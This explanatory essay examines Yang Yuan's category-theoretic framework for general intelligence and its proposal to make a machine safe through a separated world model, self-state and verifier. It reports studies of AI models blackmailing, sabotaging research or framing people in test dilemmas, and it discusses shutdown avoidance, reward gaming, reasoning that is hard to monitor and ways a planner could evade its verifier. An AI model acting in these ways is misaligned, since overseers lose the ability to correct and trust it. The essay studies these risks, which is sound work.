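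A valid proof can still rest on a wrong rule, and two of the six overstated the minimum cost of winning for this reason. The system corrected both after learning only that a lower-cost win existed. In a separate test, Claude looked for a move that would expose a planted error. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without a list of the rules the proof used, and in 29 of 42 with one. In this test, listing the rules made the error easier to find, which is much of what Yuan wants from decomposition.

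### The topos programme and the power of one model

Yuan's current work on generating software and proving theorems relies on topos theory. This work reflects his expectation that, as models improve, how to organise the parts of a task will become a key question alongside how powerful any single model is.

Recent results in mathematics are a hard test for this view. Pan and colleagues write that by October 2026, OpenAI's systems had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Anthropic's had made Lean-verified progress on the Riemann zeta function. They add that such work typically starts from definitions and formal statements fixed in advance, whereas their own system must first learn the objects and rules. The results don't settle whether organisation matters more than the power of one model, because a powerful model may also divide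 a problem into parts on its own.

Using Lean fits the other half of Yuan's view, since Lean builds a large result from small steps and checks each one. But Lean already does this without his topos programme, so the programme would have to add something else, perhaps a better way to choose the parts.

Pan and colleagues report ARC-AGI-3 scores that allow a rough comparison of the gains from a stronger model and from a better system around it. Without the ability to run code, Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7 and GPT-6 Astra 68.3. With code, GPT-6 Astra scored 100, and Opus 5 scored 99.9 inside the Algebraic World Model. Changing the system raised scores more than changing the model did, and it almost closed the gap between the two models. This supports Yuan's emphasis on organisation, but not category theory in particular, because Memento 3, a rival system that compiles a plain-language rulebook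 into code, also scored 100.

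## What does he say about general intelligence and its safety, and how did Chinese readers respond?

In *A Categorical Framework of General Intelligence*, Yuan moves from single tasks to a whole machine that perceives, plans and acts. One part stores the machine's knowledge, including its representation of itself, and another part chooses its actions. He hopes to make the machine safe by controlling how the first part feeds into the second, and he writes in the 2023 abstract that with this design "the model's human-friendliness is guaranteed". He doesn't prove this, and it depends on assumptions that recent experiments only partly support. Jia Yiyang's exposition, the most detailed Chinese response, explains the mathematics but repeats the safety claims without testing them.

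### The four parts

The sensor takes in text, images, sound and touch. The world category is a changing store of everything the machine has perceived, together with more abstract ideas. The planner monitors the world category and makes plans to meet its objectives, and the actor carries them out by writing, drawing or moving a robot. Yuan treats the sensor and the actor as input and output and concentrates on the world category and the planner.

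Formally, the world category is a functor from the natural numbers to the category of categories. It assigns each moment t a category W(t), a snapshot of the world as the machine represents it. A machine without a clock can count events instead. The sensor limits what a snapshot can contain, so a machine without vision has no image objects, and a machine exposed only to a simulation represents only that simulation. Memories are also objects, each combining an event with a time stamp. Yuan defines common sense as the largest category contained in the world categories of everyone in a group. His example is the knowledge that a dog has four legs.

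A neural network stores the world category implicitly, so nobody can look things up in it as they would in a database. When he needs exact results, Yuan assumes that this network is an ideal foundation model, whose outputs are enough to recover every arrow. Category theory often requires two routes through a diagram to give the same result, so he proposes to train the network for consistency, with a penalty of ‖f(X) − g(X)‖ for routes f and g. But a consistent representation can still be wrong. If the network gave every object the same representation, the penalty would be zero, so training also needs something that keeps different objects apart.

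### The self-state and its tests

The self-state is the presheaf that stands for the model itself. If I is the object for the model and the network is ideal, the self-state is Hom(-, I), which contains all the relations between the model and everything else it represents. A calculator that perceives only numbers and operators has no self-state, and Yuan wrote in 2023 that almost all existing programs lacked one too. He declines to say whether having a self-state amounts to being conscious.

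A self-state may be inaccurate, so he defines tests for it. A test T takes a self-state and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Suppose a model's name is "Sydney". One test looks at the arrows from I to "Sydney" and checks whether they record that this is the model's name. Given a set of tests 𝒯, the model is δ-aware of its self-state if

E[T(I)] ≥ δ, for T drawn from 𝒯.

A model that passes eight of ten equally weighted tests is 0.8-aware. If the set of tests is large, a developer can run a sample of them and report the share the model passes.

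The score depends on which tests we choose. Yuan notes that a person may not know they have a kidney stone without pain or a scan, and that many people, especially children, may not have perfect self-state awareness. An average is also a poor measure for safety, because a model could answer 99 harmless questions about itself correctly, wrongly describe what it would do to avoid being shut down, and still be 0.99-aware. Requiring a model to pass certain tests would be better.

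The first version of the definition also has a technical problem, because it defines a test as a functor from presheaves to {0, 1}. Every presheaf has an arrow to the presheaf that assigns one point to each object. If the only arrows in {0, 1} are identities, a functor must give both ends of that arrow the same value, so either every self-state passes or every self-state fails. Defining the test as an ordinary function fixes this. Yuan's method for teaching self-awareness uses −T as the training loss, but a score that jumps between 0 and 1 provides no useful gradient for training, so developers would need a graded score.

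Yuan compares this kind of learning to the rubber-hand illusion. An experimenter strokes a volunteer's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and the volunteer soon feels that the rubber hand is their own. He conjectures that a general intelligence that aligns signals from several senses will have the same kind of illusion, perhaps about some other object.

He defines empathy the way he defines self-awareness, so A has δ-empathy for B if A is δ-aware of B's state. Full empathy is impossible if the tests cover private sensors of B's that A can't read. If A can read them all, empathy and self-awareness become the same thing. The definition doesn't require A to care about B. A skilled fraudster might score highly, so a high score wouldn't make a machine safe.

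### Why he prefers diagrams to sentences

Yuan thinks machines should communicate using diagrams. He considers natural language too ambiguous and one-dimensional to convey very complex ideas well. Machines can't copy knowledge directly to each other either, because their world categories differ and neither stores its knowledge in rows. A diagram picks out exactly the objects and relations that matter, much like a sketch on a whiteboard. People aren't trained to receive thoughts this way, so the machine would translate the diagram into words for them and adjust the detail to what they already know.

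The machine would explain an answer by showing the answer's scope, which is the smallest part of the world category from which it would still give the same answer. The breadth of a scope is the number of objects in it, and its depth is the number of levels in its definitions. For example, "network flow" leads to "network", then "nodes", then "sink", which gives a depth of four. Yuan measures intelligence by the greatest breadth and depth a model can handle, and expects machines to surpass humans easily on this measure.

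He says that this kind of explanation concerns why an answer is correct, not how the network computed it. For safety we often need to know how, because a model can give good reasons for a choice that it made for other reasons. The smallest scope also may not be unique. Suppose a robot refuses to mix two chemicals, knowing that the mixture is toxic and that its owner has forbidden mixing them. Either fact alone would produce the refusal, so there are two smallest scopes, and the definition doesn't determine which fact the robot acted on.

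### The safety argument

Yuan regards a machine with both superhuman general intelligence and self-state awareness as potentially very dangerous if it gets out of control. He doesn't think that an unchangeable goal is the answer. In a later version of the paper, he gives the example of a robot that must put one user first and may therefore ignore everyone else. He proposes the following instead:

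1. Developers keep the world category separate from the planner, and information passes only from the world category to the planner. The world category then has no strategic reason to mislead anyone, so developers can test it directly.
2. They inspect the self-state and, if necessary, train it further until the machine represents itself as friendly to humans. The later version suggests "harmless robot for human happiness".
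3. A fixed function takes the self-state and the current situation and returns an objective. In effect, it works out what a human-friendly model should do in this situation.
4. The planner acts on that objective. In the later version, a verifier with frozen weights checks each step against the self-state, and it raises an alarm and stops the machine if something is wrong.

If every step works, the machine should behave well. But the paper has no theorem about friendliness, so the guarantee depends entirely on the evidence for each step.

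### Can the parts stay separate?

A standard language model uses the same weights to represent the world and to choose the next word, so developers would have to build the separation in. There is some evidence that they can divide up a model's knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a way to confine knowledge that has both helpful and harmful uses to modules that developers can switch on or off. This separates one subject from others, whereas Yuan needs to separate knowledge from planning. His group's Algebraic World Model comes closer because it keeps its rules in separate programs, but only for small games.

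Even with a perfect one-way connection, the planner could still affect the world category, because its actions change the environment, the sensor detects the change, and the world category updates. The planner could therefore influence its own self-state through what it chose to do and look at. Yuan's rubber-hand conjecture makes this more worrying, because it implies that a general intelligence would readily revise its sense of itself when the right signals arrived together. An outsider could also exploit this by feeding the sensor misleading signals.

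The planner might also have a reason to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards that come from the environment, but in Yuan's framework the reward depends on the world category. A cleaning robot could then remove the mess from its world category by not looking at it.

Developers would also have to find and read the self-state inside the network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says this kind of work has become more urgent at Anthropic because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports Yuan's plan to inspect the representation itself instead of relying on what the machine writes. But the methods still need improvement and evaluation,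 so his claim in the later version that there are "few barriers" to building the framework seems too optimistic.

### Does a friendly self-description govern behaviour?

Even if developers could read the self-state and found it friendly, they would still need to know whether the machine would act accordingly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested something similar. They trained experimental versions of Claude on different kinds of text, then put the models in fictional dilemmas that gave them the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

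| Content of the training text | Test | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | average of the three dilemmas | 22% | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | average of the three dilemmas | 22% | about 3% |
| An AI advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | average of the three dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
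| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about well-behaved AIs | blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The last row is closest to Yuan's proposal. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, the training made blackmail much less common. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Examples of good behaviour alone helped only a little, while examples with ethical reasoning helped much more. This supports Yuan's view that developers should shape how a machine understands its role, not just give it a fixed goal.

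However, a model may not apply a friendly description to itself. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario's AI had a name other than Claude. Even after the new training, models gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. In Yuan's terms, the world category can contain an accurate and friendly object called "Claude" that isn't firmly connected to the self-state. His "Sydney" test checks this kind of connection, but a model could know its name and still not act like the character it has learned about.

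Kutasov and colleagues describe their methods as only part of the solution. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Self-description seems to influence behaviour without reliably controlling it. The experiments also trained the whole network, which may have changed how the models plan as well as how they represent themselves, so we can't infer that editing a separate self-state would work equally well.

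Yuan answers that the objective function would force behaviour to follow the self-state. But this function has to determine what a harmless robot for human happiness should do when, say, a patient refuses a treatment that would probably help. That is a large part of the problem of making AI safe, and he doesn't explain how the function would solve it. In the first version, developers hard-code the objectives as the function's output, while in the later version the model computes the function from its world category. Yuan recognises that changes in the world category could then lead to unintended goals, so he adds the frozen verifier. But because the machine keeps learning and the verifier can't, the verifier may eventually have to judge plans it doesn't understand.

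### Jia's exposition and other Chinese responses

Jia's exposition for the Swarma Club (集智俱乐部) followed the first version of the paper almost section by section. Its four marked comments (解读) are all about the mathematics. They introduce presheaves as unfamiliar spaces, relate arrows between objects to maps between their features, explain tasks, and describe how limits carry over to presheaves.

Jia's comment on tasks simplifies too much. He suggests defining a task as Hom(-, Y) for some object Y, which makes it easy to apply the Yoneda lemma. But every such task is representable, so by Yuan's earlier theorem an ideal model could solve all of them by prompting. The definition therefore leaves out the tasks that prompting can't solve.

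Some of Jia's unmarked additions are more interesting. Jia reads the natural numbers as a category with an arrow from each moment to every later one, so there must be a functor from each snapshot of the world to the next. This makes it hard for a machine to correct mistakes. If the machine has an arrow recording that Alice works for Bob and then learns that she doesn't, the functor can't drop that arrow and must send it to some arrow in the new snapshot. Jia doesn't discuss this problem. Jia also defines a scope as "a minimal" subcategory where Yuan has "the minimum", and Jia's wording allows for cases like the robot with two reasons to refuse.

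Jia also describes a study of 353 participants by Lush and colleagues, in which more suggestible people tended to experience the rubber-hand illusion more strongly. Expectation may therefore explain part of the effect, which would weaken Yuan's explanation that the brain is matching sight with touch. Jia presents both without noting the tension between them.

Jia's piece has no marked comment on safety. Jia repeats the claims that separating the world category ensures the model always tells the truth, and that developers then only need to check the self-state to ensure friendly behaviour. The introduction to the piece is more cautious about the framework as a whole. According to it, perhaps no framework can be called truly general, but a mathematical one is important even if people dispute parts of it. This is one reader's account, so it can't show how Chinese researchers in general received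 the paper.

Other Chinese coverage concerns Yuan's later work. QbitAI's *清华姚期智团队新作* (2026), an enthusiastic article from a technology news outlet, compares the rules that GPT-6 Astra writes down while playing games to the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. In this comparison, the Algebraic World Model looks for something like Kepler's laws. The model finished all 183 levels of ARC-AGI-3 with 43% of the human baseline's actions. On the impossible levels, its two rivals identified the level as unwinnable in only five of their twelve runs, and in four of those five they gave the wrong minimum number of moves. These results are relevant to Yuan's ideas about modelling and proof, but not to whether a friendly self-state makes a machine safe.

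Yuan has continued to develop his theory of intelligent systems. In July 2026 he gave a talk in Shanghai on a theoretical framework for agents, according to 科学网's *清华大学创办英文期刊iFuture亮相WAIC 2026* (2026). *Calculus of Intelligence*, a related paper by Yuan and Yao, was the first paper formally published in Tsinghua's new journal *iFuture*. Yao is the journal's editor-in-chief and the journal supplied the news item, so neither the publication nor the coverage is much evidence of what independent readers think.

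A Chinese survey from August 2026, *Continuous Methodological Spectrum for Mechanistic Research on Large Models*, helps to place this kind of theory, though it is a general survey and not a reply to Yuan. It divides research on how large models work into four approaches:

- Mathematics proves theorems about models' limits under idealised assumptions.
- Physics looks for statistical laws through controlled experiments.
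- Biology examines circuits and functions inside a model.
- Psychology studies a model through its responses.

The survey treats the four as complementary. Yuan's framework belongs mainly to the first, but his safety proposal would need the third to locate a self-state and the fourth to test whether that state predicts behaviour. A companion article, *Informational, Computational, and Statistical Limits of Large Language Models*, focuses on limits that Yuan usually assumes do not apply, including circuit depth, how far a model can compress its data, and how many examples it needs. It also recommends attention to verification and whole systems as well as scale, which is close to Yuan's current priorities.
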